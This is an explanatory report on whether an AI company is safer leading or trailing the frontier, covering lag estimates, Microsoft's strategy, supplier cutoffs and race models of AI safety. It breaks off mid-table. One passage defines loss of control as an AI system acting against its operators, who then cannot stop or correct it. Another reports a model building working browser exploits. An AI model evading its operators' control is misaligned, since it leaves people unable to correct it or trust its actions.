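# Whether it is safer for a technology firm to lead in AI or to be behind

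## What does it mean to be behind the AI frontier?

The AI frontier is the set of the most capable AI models at a given date, whether or not the public can use them. In late 2026, three American firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train most of these models. Other technology companies are behind. Some train their own general-purpose models, which match the frontier months later, and many more build products on models they buy or download. Whether being behind is safer than leading depends partly on whose safety is meant, since a choice that protects a firm can put everyone else at greater risk, and vice versa.

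The usual measure of being behind is lag, the time between a capability first appearing at the frontier and a given firm matching it. Lag is hard to determine because capability can only be inferred from test scores, and developers do not release some of their best models.

### How researchers measure the lag

Most published estimates compare groups of models rather than groups of firms. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its output. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) covers eight major releases from that month, by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, and all eight are closed.

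The best open-weight models mostly come from firms that trail, so researchers can use the gap between open and closed models to estimate how far behind those firms are. The estimate is rough because OpenAI has published the weights of some smaller models, while Meta and Alibaba, which trail, sell several of their strongest models only through an API.

The main general estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standardised tests, into one number. A statistical model uses the overlapping results to infer how hard each benchmark is, so that success on a hard test carries more information. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

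To convert scores into time, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The lag is the time between the two dates, and it averaged four months. To test significance, Epoch AI resampled its benchmark scores, recomputed the index each time, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. That rule is lenient, and under a stricter one that required the open model's point estimate to be higher, the average lag was six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

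How the lag is measured matters because capability jumps with each release, and a trailing model usually falls between two frontier models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 notes that comparing a trailing model with the nearest frontier model above or below it will overstate or understate the lag. He prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both groups, although these hide sudden changes of pace. A lag in months also doesn't show how far the frontier has moved since the matched model's release. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51 on another composite index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model already scored 60.

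Small revisions to the scores can change the measured lag a good deal. Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. On the scores Epoch AI published that May, the model had reached a level that the frontier first reached on 5 February, two months earlier. On the scores in a later Epoch AI analysis, with data into June, the frontier had reached that level on 11 December 2025, which makes the lag nearly four months. The models had not changed, but Epoch AI refits the index as results come in, and the refit had moved Muse Spark and one OpenAI model by about half a point each, in opposite directions.

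These errors could go either way, but two known biases make the gap look too small. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones, and leading firms do not always release their most capable models. Data from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) offer some support for the first bias. In October the company rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that 60% of the score rests on private tests or held-out answers, and the gap between the best closed and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12. The new version also used different, harder tasks, so the use of private tests and answers may explain only part of the change. The 12-point figure also counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open model, although its Chinese developer, Moonshot, had not yet released its weights. The best models available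 to download at the time were 26 points behind.

Newer figures do not overturn the four-month estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the organisation's work, still has the May figure as its latest general estimate, though narrower tests give longer lags, of about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven for cyber capability. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary and so a weaker source, reports on a tracker kept by the engineer Sebastian Raschka. He measures the time from the release of a public closed model to the release of an open model's weights, where the closed model's score is equal or higher. Most open models were two to six months behind when they were released. A model's lag is smallest on its release day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it and 93 days behind by 3 December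 2026, because no better open model had appeared.

### How often the lead changes

Frontier models overtake one another faster than open models catch up with them. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days from March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for even a third as long. From February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4, to June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The 17 models that led in that period held first place for a median of about seven weeks.

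The phrase suits models better than firms, because the lead passes between firms more slowly than the headline number implies. OpenAI held five of the six longest leads, and in 2025 it replaced its own leading model twice in a row, when GPT-5 overtook o3-pro in August and GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 in October. Anthropic, by contrast, had gone more than a year without the top score when Claude Fable 5 took it in June 2026, according to ProPakistani. Epoch AI also counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader, and some of the 17 differences fall within the margin of error.

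The lead in AI still changes quickly. In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis index with 58. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then passed it by one point, as Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported. By mid-November, Anthropic led again with Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a few days later.

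Which model leads depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a benchmark of work in fields such as chip design and finance. The Artificial Analysis index still ranked Fable 5.2 first, but only at its maximum effort setting, where the model does the most computation per task. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (thezvi) pointed out that the top models tied at 62 one effort setting lower. Trailing firms can also lead on individual tests. When Artificial Analysis launched its new index, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on one of the nine tests and Meta's Muse Wonder Full on another, although both models were well behind overall.

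Nearly every firm is behind most of the time. If three firms took equal turns in first place, each would be behind two-thirds of the time, and all other firms would always be behind. But being a few weeks or a point or two behind, as Google and OpenAI often are, is different from being months behind. It therefore makes sense to call any firm a leader if its best model matches the top model within measurement error, and to reserve "follower" for firms that are some months behind.

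### Leaders, followers and downstream firms

A leader is a firm whose best model is at the frontier, as Anthropic's Fable 5.2 currently is. A follower trains its own general models but trails by some months, as Moonshot does with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A downstream firm, such as Cognition, which sells AI tools for programmers, builds products on models that another company trained. AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*, a news aggregator, reports that Cognition made its coding model SWE-2.1 by further training an open-weight model from Moonshot.

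Cognition used fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to change its behaviour. This gives a downstream firm a customised model without the expense of training one from scratch. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A follower can use it to gain some of a leader's ability without having the leader's weights.

One firm can occupy two positions at once. Amazon trains open-weight models, and HeadTopics reports that, by Raschka's count, its Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier at release. Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's Claude through its Bedrock cloud service, so it is both a follower and a downstream firm. Microsoft is another example, since its strategy mixes its own models with those of others. Google competes with Anthropic for first place and also offers Claude to its own cloud customers, so a leader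 can be a downstream firm too.

How far a firm's own models lag the frontier can therefore be a poor guide to the capability it can use. A company that pays for Fable 5.2 can use a frontier model on the day it comes out, while Moonshot, which has far more expertise in training models, has to wait until its own catch up. But buyers get only what the developer chooses to sell. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos has fewer, and organisations must apply to Anthropic and pass verification before they can use it.

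Firms also trail for different reasons, and the lag alone does not show which reason applies. Meta seems to have chosen to trail with Muse Ember. PYMNTS gives its price as $0.10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), against $8 for Fable 5.2. It describes Muse Ember as a model for repetitive work under the direction of a larger one, and Meta did not need the top score to sell such a model. Google's lag in the first part of 2026 looks more like failure. Tom's Hardware described the company as "languishing with irregular releases for much of the year" before Gemini 4 Carbon. Many cases are less clear, because a firm that tried to lead and failed has an incentive to say afterwards that it never meant to lead.

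A company that chose to trail can plan its budget and its promises to customers around that position. One that tried to lead and fell behind has already spent money on the attempt and may be under pressure to recover it. A developer can also appear to fall behind by withholding its best model. It may drop in public rankings even though its actual position, which includes unreleased models, is unchanged.

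### Danger to the firm and danger to the world

In this debate, "dangerous" can mean harmful to the firm or harmful to the world. Harm to the firm includes losing sales to a rival with a better model, being liable for damage its products cause, and losing access to a model its products depend on when the developer withdraws it. Such withdrawals are ordinary. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5.2 in service only until November 2027. Harm to the world includes accidents, deliberate misuse, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it.

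Several leading developers have a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which safeguards dangerous capabilities require. These frameworks mainly aim to prevent harm to the world, although the developer bears the cost. Firms that rely on others' safety work while contributing less than their share are free-riding.

A model can rank well below the leader and still be harmful. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was 26 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026. That month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could build working one-click attacks on the Firefox browser from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The damage from such attacks depends on what a model can do and who has access to it. A better model elsewhere helps only if defenders use it in time.

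Reducing one of the two kinds of danger can also increase the other, as happened when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber. PYMNTS reports that the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox during testing, and that OpenAI limited it to approved security customers. The restriction lowers the risk to the world from misuse, because attackers cannot simply buy access, but OpenAI has to turn away paying customers, some of whom may go to a less careful supplier. OpenAI would lose less business if restricted access became a release norm, a shared expectation about who gets a new model, when, and with what safeguards. Google took a similar course with Gemini 4 Carbon, which it offered to cyber defenders first. A firm that keeps such a tool from attackers may also spare itself some liability, which would offset part of the lost business.

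## Is it commercially safer to follow than to lead?

The best-known commercial argument for following comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and co-founded the AI lab DeepMind. In an April 2025 interview, covered in NBC San Diego's *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*, he said Microsoft preferred to build models "three or six months behind" the frontier. He called this "off-frontier" and said the aim was to play "a very tight second".

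His argument was about the firm's safety rather than the world's. Training the best model is very expensive, and Microsoft saw no need to duplicate what its partner OpenAI was already spending. A firm that waits can also see what customers do with a new capability, then train a cheaper model for those uses alone. It takes less technical risk because it knows that the result is achievable and often roughly how, whereas a leader pays for a training run before anyone knows whether the method will work. Followers may also avoid some of the problems of being first, such as the training pauses and government investigations that leaders faced in 2026.

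Microsoft trailed the frontier in training its own models, but it did not have to rely on six-month-old models because it could buy access to newer ones. Its Copilot assistant ran on OpenAI's models, and when OpenAI introduced its o1 reasoning model in September 2024, Microsoft offered a similar feature within weeks. The off-frontier strategy therefore depends on how much a firm saves by training late and how safely it can buy the capabilities its own models lack.

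### How fast does catching up get cheaper?

Researchers agree that the cost of matching an old capability falls quickly, but their estimates of how quickly vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a firm that waits six months needs about 40% less computation than the leader did. At the ends of the range, it needs 56% or 26% less.

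The price of using a finished model has fallen much faster. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. If those rates held steady, waiting six months would cut the price by two-thirds in the slowest case and 97% in the fastest.

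Ho and colleagues' estimate isolates the effect of better training methods, while Epoch AI's prices also reflect cheaper chips, smaller models and competition that lowers sellers' profits. A firm deciding when to train a model should look mainly at the first estimate, and a firm deciding when to buy access to one should look at the second. Neither covers the whole cost of catching up, which also includes staff, data and failed experiments.

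Microsoft's own figures are more recent, but the company has products to sell. In October 2026 Suleyman told employees that Microsoft had a better base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had trained it with a quarter of the computation, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. A base model is the product of the first, most general stage of training, so the claim is weak evidence of how the finished models compare. OpenAI had also moved on to its GPT-6 models by then. If the claim is right, Microsoft used 75% less computation, a much larger saving than Ho and colleagues' range implies for a lag of a few months.

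Microsoft may also be a poor guide to what other followers would save. Suleyman's comparison used Microsoft's technical information about OpenAI's models, and Microsoft has contractual rights to much of OpenAI's technology. A follower without such rights would have to work out more for itself.

Distillation is another way to save money. According to Semafor, Chinese firms such as DeepSeek have used it to produce free versions of American models, but Suleyman refuses to let Microsoft do so. OpenAI's terms of service forbid customers from using its outputs to train rival models, so distillation can damage a follower's relations with the leader. A follower that also buys from the leader risks losing access to its models.

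Even a large saving does not always become profit, because the price of old capabilities falls along with the cost of building them. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5. Its recommended replacement, GPT-6.2 Sol, is more capable and costs the same, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). A follower that matched GPT-5 in late 2026 could not expect to charge close to $10. Selling last year's capability as a standalone product is a weak business unless the seller is much cheaper than everyone else.

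A firm that uses models inside its own products can keep more of the saving. A spreadsheet user pays for the spreadsheet, so if a cheaper model handles the request equally well, the software company keeps the difference. Suleyman (2026) claimed in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* that Microsoft's specialised models often cut the cost of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, by 50–90%. One image model cut it by up to 84% in PowerPoint, and a voice model cut it by up to 89% in a call-centre product. These figures exclude what Microsoft spent to train the models.

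The quality claims are also narrower than they first appear. Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) reports that the company's Excel model is level with GPT-5.6 "for the most common tasks". A follower should do well on such tasks because it already knows which ones matter and can train for them. The result is not evidence that the model could handle an unusual request.

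The savings from a cheaper model also depend on which rival's model it replaces. In November 2026 Microsoft said that its coding model MAI Code 2 reached 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's performance at 40% of the price, and 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's performance at 5% of the price. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* cautions that the comparisons rest on selected benchmarks and that promotional discounts may explain some of the price advantage.

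### Microsoft's change of course

When Suleyman argued for following in an April 2025 interview, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI did not allow it to lead. The contract barred Microsoft from its own research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, and capped the computation it could use to train a model, according to Fortune (2025). The Decoder had earlier reported that the ban was meant to last until 2030 (*Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*). Suleyman later called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's size. His interview is therefore weak evidence that a firm with a free choice would follow, although his points about cost could still be right.

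The two companies renegotiated in October 2025. The new terms allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners (Microsoft, 2025). If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had achieved AGI, a computation limit would still apply, but the limit was far above the size of the leading systems of the time. Microsoft also kept rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, and to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 at the latest.

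Suleyman announced a "superintelligence" team nine days later. By late April 2026 the companies had amended the agreement again. Microsoft kept its licence, which runs until 2032, but lost exclusivity, and OpenAI became free to sell all its products through rival cloud services. Microsoft's privileged access to a leader became less useful for winning customers, because competitors could now offer the same models.

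On 2 June 2026 Microsoft launched seven models of its own. The most prominent was MAI-Thinking-1, its first general reasoning model, which Microsoft (2026) said matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays*, Suleyman acknowledged that Anthropic had since released two more advanced models and was several months ahead. That was about the lag Microsoft intended under its off-frontier strategy.

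Microsoft built its own model partly to save money. Suleyman said that many people at the company were spending millions of dollars on AI tokens, and that it aimed to reduce and ultimately "eliminate" what it paid Anthropic. Microsoft can buy OpenAI's models at a discount until 2032 but has no comparable deal with Anthropic, so it saves more by replacing Claude than by replacing OpenAI's models. It told employees in some divisions that they would lose access to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. People familiar with the decision told Semafor that Microsoft wanted both to cut costs and to improve its own tool by having employees use it. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July the company was also sending requests from some app features to its own models.

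Much of this seems to complete the off-frontier strategy rather than refute it. Suleyman had said in April 2025 that Microsoft must become self-sufficient in the long run, and most of the models it has released since are cheap, specialised and somewhat behind the frontier. In its security system MDASH, for example, a small Microsoft model handles up to 90% of the tasks, and the hardest ones go to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Suleyman claims that the combination beat Anthropic's Mythos by 12 percentage points on a cybersecurity benchmark, at half the cost.

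Other evidence suggests that Suleyman has changed his mind. In 2025 he called it unnecessary to duplicate the work of building the best model. A year later, in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, Suleyman (2026) promised a rapid increase in computing power and announced a laboratory meant to push the frontier. Microsoft says it is also developing a general-purpose frontier model, which is the duplication he had argued against.

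The most plausible reading is that Microsoft still believes in following on tasks it knows, but no longer thinks following is enough on its own. Its specialised models make routine work cheaper, but it still buys frontier models for harder work, which exposes it to its suppliers' prices and decisions. Only its own frontier model would remove that exposure entirely.

Microsoft's experience also shows that access to the best models does not guarantee the best products. Semafor's reporter argued that Microsoft moved first with Copilot and then lost ground to ChatGPT among consumers, and to Claude and Cursor among programmers. By the June launch, Microsoft's shares had fallen 16% that year as investors worried about competitors and weak demand for Copilot. A firm that trails for such reasons would need more than a better model to catch up. Few followers also have as large a stake in a leader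 as Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, worth roughly $135 billion, and so gains when OpenAI does well.

### What a supplier can do to its customers

A firm that relies on another company's model faces several commercial risks, the most ordinary of which is cost. The Next Web reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee per tool each month. Walmart also limited the use of an internal assistant. Employees at both companies used more than the companies had planned for, though the price per token had not necessarily risen. A company with no alternative model has to pay for the extra use or ration it.

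Prices can also rise when a supplier retires a model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 in its API on 11 December 2026, after six months' notice, and requests to those models will then return an error. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs four times as much per input token and two and a half times as much per output token. A smaller new model, GPT-6 Luna, is cheaper than GPT-5 mini, but customers have to test whether it is good enough.

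Firms that have fine-tuned a model also lose that work when the model is retired, because fine-tuned versions of GPT-5 and the others will stop working on the same day as the originals. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) explains that Google instead automatically redirects requests for some retired models to newer ones. The customer's software keeps running, but its answers, speed and costs can all change. A firm can avoid both problems by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own servers, but it will then lag further behind the leading models.

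A supplier may also withdraw access from a particular customer, as OpenAI planned to do with Cursor, a popular AI tool for programmers. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX wanted a coding product that could compete with those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and it was already training a model with Cursor. The price is some indication of what a company may pay to catch up quickly.

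The purchase closed on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would provide no new models before then. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership. OpenAI said Musk's companies had broken contracts before, so it could not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, Musk had admitted in court that xAI used OpenAI's outputs to train its own models. So distillation by xAI contributed to Cursor losing a supplier once both companies had the same owner.

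OpenAI also had a competitive motive, since its own coding tool, Codex, competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that the decision made access to models "a competitive instrument". Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. Either way, customers take a greater risk when they rely on a supplier that sells a rival product, because it has less to lose by ending the relationship.

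The cutoff never took full effect. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December. SpaceX had just renamed Cursor as Grok Build, which now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The deal adds protections on how SpaceX may use the models' outputs, and OpenAI said technical progress by the two teams made the deal possible. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. SpaceX may therefore have paid more to keep its access.

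Cursor could have survived losing OpenAI's models. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said they served about 5% of user traffic, and Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* adds that users could still have reached OpenAI's models with their own API keys or through cloud services. But Truell said Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure" for its business. The threat alone may have done Cursor some harm, because customers choosing a coding tool that autumn could not know which models Cursor would offer by Christmas.

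Windsurf, another coding tool, had less warning. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was about to buy the company. Varun Mohan, then Windsurf's chief executive, said Anthropic gave less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf that July, and Anthropic restored access. In both cases the trouble began when a rival of the supplier bought the customer or seemed about to, so a downstream firm can at least predict when this risk is highest.

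The loss of a model for reasons unconnected with the customer is harder to predict. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 showed that even a leading model can go out of service. In July of that year, Suleyman wrote that every business must assume any model it depends on "could disappear" because of a security incident, a disagreement over business or policy, or a geopolitical change. He advised keeping a product's memory, data and surrounding software independent of any one family of models, so that the firm can replace the model without rebuilding the product. This advice is sensible, though Microsoft sells alternative models and benefits if customers agree with him.

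Some models, such as GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5.2, never reach most customers. Microsoft also began by offering its November 2026 cybersecurity model to only a small group. A second supplier gives little protection if every leader restricts similar models. A firm that trains its own models can eventually match the restricted capability, but until then any approved competitors can use it and the firm cannot.

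### A worked comparison

A simple calculation with invented dollar amounts and probabilities shows how these costs interact. Suppose a software company earns $2 billion a year from an AI product, before the cost of training a model. It could lead by training a frontier model each year for $1 billion. Or it could stay six months behind, buy access to a frontier model from one supplier for its hardest tasks, and pass that cost on to its customers.

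If training costs fall at Ho and colleagues' central rate, waiting six months saves 40%, or $400 million a year. Suppose that an eighth of the product's earnings goes to rivals with newer models, which costs the follower $250 million. Suppose too that there is a 10% chance each year that the supplier withdraws access, and that this would cost $600 million in lost customers and emergency rebuilding. The expected cost of that risk is 10% of $600 million, or $60 million. Following then comes out ahead by $90 million a year:

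400 − 250 − 60 = 90

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results, in millions of dollars a year:

| Assumption | Saving from waiting | Lost earnings | Expected cost of losing the supplier | Gain from following |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting case | 400 | 250 | 60 | 90 |
| Training costs halve every 14 months instead of 8 | 260 | 250 | 60 | −50 |
| Rivals take twice as much of the earnings | 400 | 500 | 60 | −160 |
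| The supplier is twice as likely to withdraw | 400 | 250 | 120 | 30 |
| A second supplier cuts the loss to $100 million | 400 | 250 | 10 | 140 |

The result is most sensitive to the share of the product's earnings that rivals take. The starting case assumes 12.5%, and leading becomes the better choice if the share exceeds 17%. The risk of losing the supplier would have to rise from 10% to more than 25% a year to have the same effect. Leading also becomes the better choice if technical progress takes longer than about 11 months to halve training costs, which is within Ho and colleagues' range.

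The share of earnings at risk probably varies considerably between products. Most people who use AI in a spreadsheet want help with common tasks and are unlikely to change their office software because a rival's model scores a few points higher. Programmers can often switch models from a menu and may notice the difference within a day. A company could therefore be right to follow in one product but not in another, which fits Microsoft's practice of using its own models for some tasks and buying others.

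The calculation leaves out what a leader can earn by selling its model to other firms. Anthropic's models had become the default for business coding tools by mid-2026, according to The Next Web, and the company was preparing a stock market listing that could value it at more than $1 trillion. Including such sales would make leading look better for a firm that succeeded, but it would also put more at risk for one that spent the $1 billion and still came second, because that firm would have spent as much as a leader but could charge only what a follower charges.

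Expected values also equate a rare, large loss with a small annual bill. Microsoft could absorb a $600 million loss in a bad year, but an equally likely loss of the same size could bankrupt a small downstream firm. Such a firm has good reason to pay more than the expected loss of $60 million a year to avoid the risk, most obviously by keeping a second supplier ready.

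## Do firms that are behind take more risks?

A firm that tried to lead in AI and fell behind can settle for its position or gamble on something that might put it in front. Economists have studied this choice since the 1980s with models of contests, in which rivals compete for a prize that goes mostly or entirely to the winner. In several of these models, a trailing competitor takes more risks than the leader, but in others it gives up.

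In contest theory, a risky choice is one with unpredictable results. SpaceX took this kind of risk when it paid $60 billion for Cursor, and if the purchase fails, SpaceX's shareholders will bear most of the loss. A follower that skips safety tests to release a model sooner takes a different kind of risk, because other people could suffer much of the harm. Contest theory applies to that kind of risk only if cutting safety work helps a firm gain on its rivals.

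### Why a trailing firm gambles

Suppose that a follower is some points behind a leader on a capability index, and that whichever firm is ahead in a year wins the market. Each can use a familiar research method or an experimental one. Both methods bring the same average gain, but the results of the familiar one have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 3 points, and those of the experimental one have a standard deviation of 10. If the results are normally distributed and one firm's luck does not affect the other's, the follower has these chances of winning:

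| Methods chosen | 2 points behind | 10 points behind | 30 points behind |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both firms use the familiar method | 32% | 1% | almost 0% |
| Only the follower experiments | 42% | 17% | 0.2% |
| Both firms experiment | 44% | 24% | 2% |

A follower that is 10 points behind will almost certainly lose if it uses the familiar method. Experimenting raises its chance of winning to 17%, and a bad result does it little harm because the reward for second place is the same however far behind it finishes. If the leader experiments too, the follower's chance rises to 24%, so the leader does better with the familiar method.

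Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, proved that in a race with no fixed end, under certain conditions, the leader chooses the safer option and the follower the riskier one. He compared this to the intuition in sport that the losing side has nothing to lose, which is why an ice hockey team that is a goal down near the end replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker. *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* found a similar pattern in a race with two stages of innovation, where the leader invests more and the follower is more likely to choose the riskier of two research paths that need the same effort on average.

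The leader does not always play safe, however. Cabral and Anderson's *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance* models a contest in which competitors earn money throughout, depending on how far ahead they are. This is closer to the AI market than a contest with a single prize at the end. Patient competitors play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind, but when neither is far ahead, both may take risks. First place among AI models has changed hands every few weeks since 2024, so on this theory the leading firms may be taking as much risk as the firms just behind them.

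A follower can also gamble by doing something different from the leader. If it uses the same methods, the two firms will tend to succeed or fail together, and the gap between them will stay about the same. In *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000), the follower therefore chooses a different research path even though it is less promising. This gives it a better chance of overtaking, but on average the leader's advantage grows. By this reasoning, distillation suits a firm that is content to follow, since copying a leader's outputs can keep it close behind at low cost but is unlikely to put it in front.

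### When a trailing firm gives up

A follower 30 points behind has only a 0.2% chance of winning by experimenting. Unless the experiment costs very little, the firm does better to leave the race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* shows that even a tiny head start can drive rivals out when a trailing firm cannot jump ahead. Competition survives if research has several stages, which gives the follower later chances to overtake, or if firms cannot see exactly how much their rivals are investing. AI development has both features, since models come in generations and companies keep much of their research secret.

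In 2005, the economist Philippe Aghion and four co-authors found that, across industries, innovation first rose and then fell as competition increased. They argued that strong competition encourages firms that are level with their rivals to innovate, because they want to escape it, but discourages firms that are behind, because they would earn little by catching up. Falling prices for old AI capabilities could similarly discourage AI firms that are behind.

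Experiments with tournaments offer some support for the idea that competitors take more risks when they are losing. According to the summary of earlier research in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people often take more risks when their chance of winning is low, when risk-taking improves their relative performance, or when more of the reward goes to the winner. But the results also vary with the rules, the participants' gender, and whether they have won or lost before.

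Contest theory therefore predicts that firms are most likely to take big risks when they are losing but still have a realistic chance of winning, rather than that risk-taking rises steadily as they fall further behind. A firm that has given up on winning is probably less dangerous to the world than one that is desperate to catch up, although it may also spend less on making its existing products safe.

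### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of how a race affects AI safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

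The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", a measure of how much the team minds losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that e = 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

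Suppose that all teams know one another's capabilities, and call the gap between the best two D. If the top team chooses safety level s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D, because it has to make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions. If it does so, its expected payoff is just under s − D. If it lets the top team win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

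s − D ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The top team wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, since its payoff is its safety level, s. But if it sets s above D/e, the second team gains by cutting its precautions and overtaking. The top team therefore chooses D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1, because safety cannot exceed 100%.

With e = 0.4 and D = 0.2, the winner's safety level is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. To win, the second team would have to reduce its safety to just under 0.3. It would get slightly less than 0.3 from winning and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from losing, so it has nothing to gain by winning. If the top team raised its safety to 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. It would then get almost 0.4 from winning and only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 from losing, so it would overtake the top team.

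Halving the gap to 0.1 halves the winner's safety to 0.25 and raises the chance of disaster to 75%. The second team is again indifferent, since it would get 0.15 whether it won or lost. Complete safety requires a gap of at least 0.4. These results match the formula for the winner's safety in both Armstrong et al. and Bova et al.

The follower takes more risks than the leader in this model. The top team stops at a safety level of D/e only because any more precautions would let the second team win. The second team's safety level is therefore lower by D, at 0.3 and 0.15 in the two examples. But the second team loses, so its lack of precautions never directly causes a disaster. The danger comes from the leader, which gives up safety to stay in front.

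### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous because the best two are then likely to be closer together. The effect of information is less obvious. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know everyone's capabilities with teams that know only their own and teams that know nobody's, including their own. With e = 0.4 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, their formulas give these average chances of disaster:

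| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
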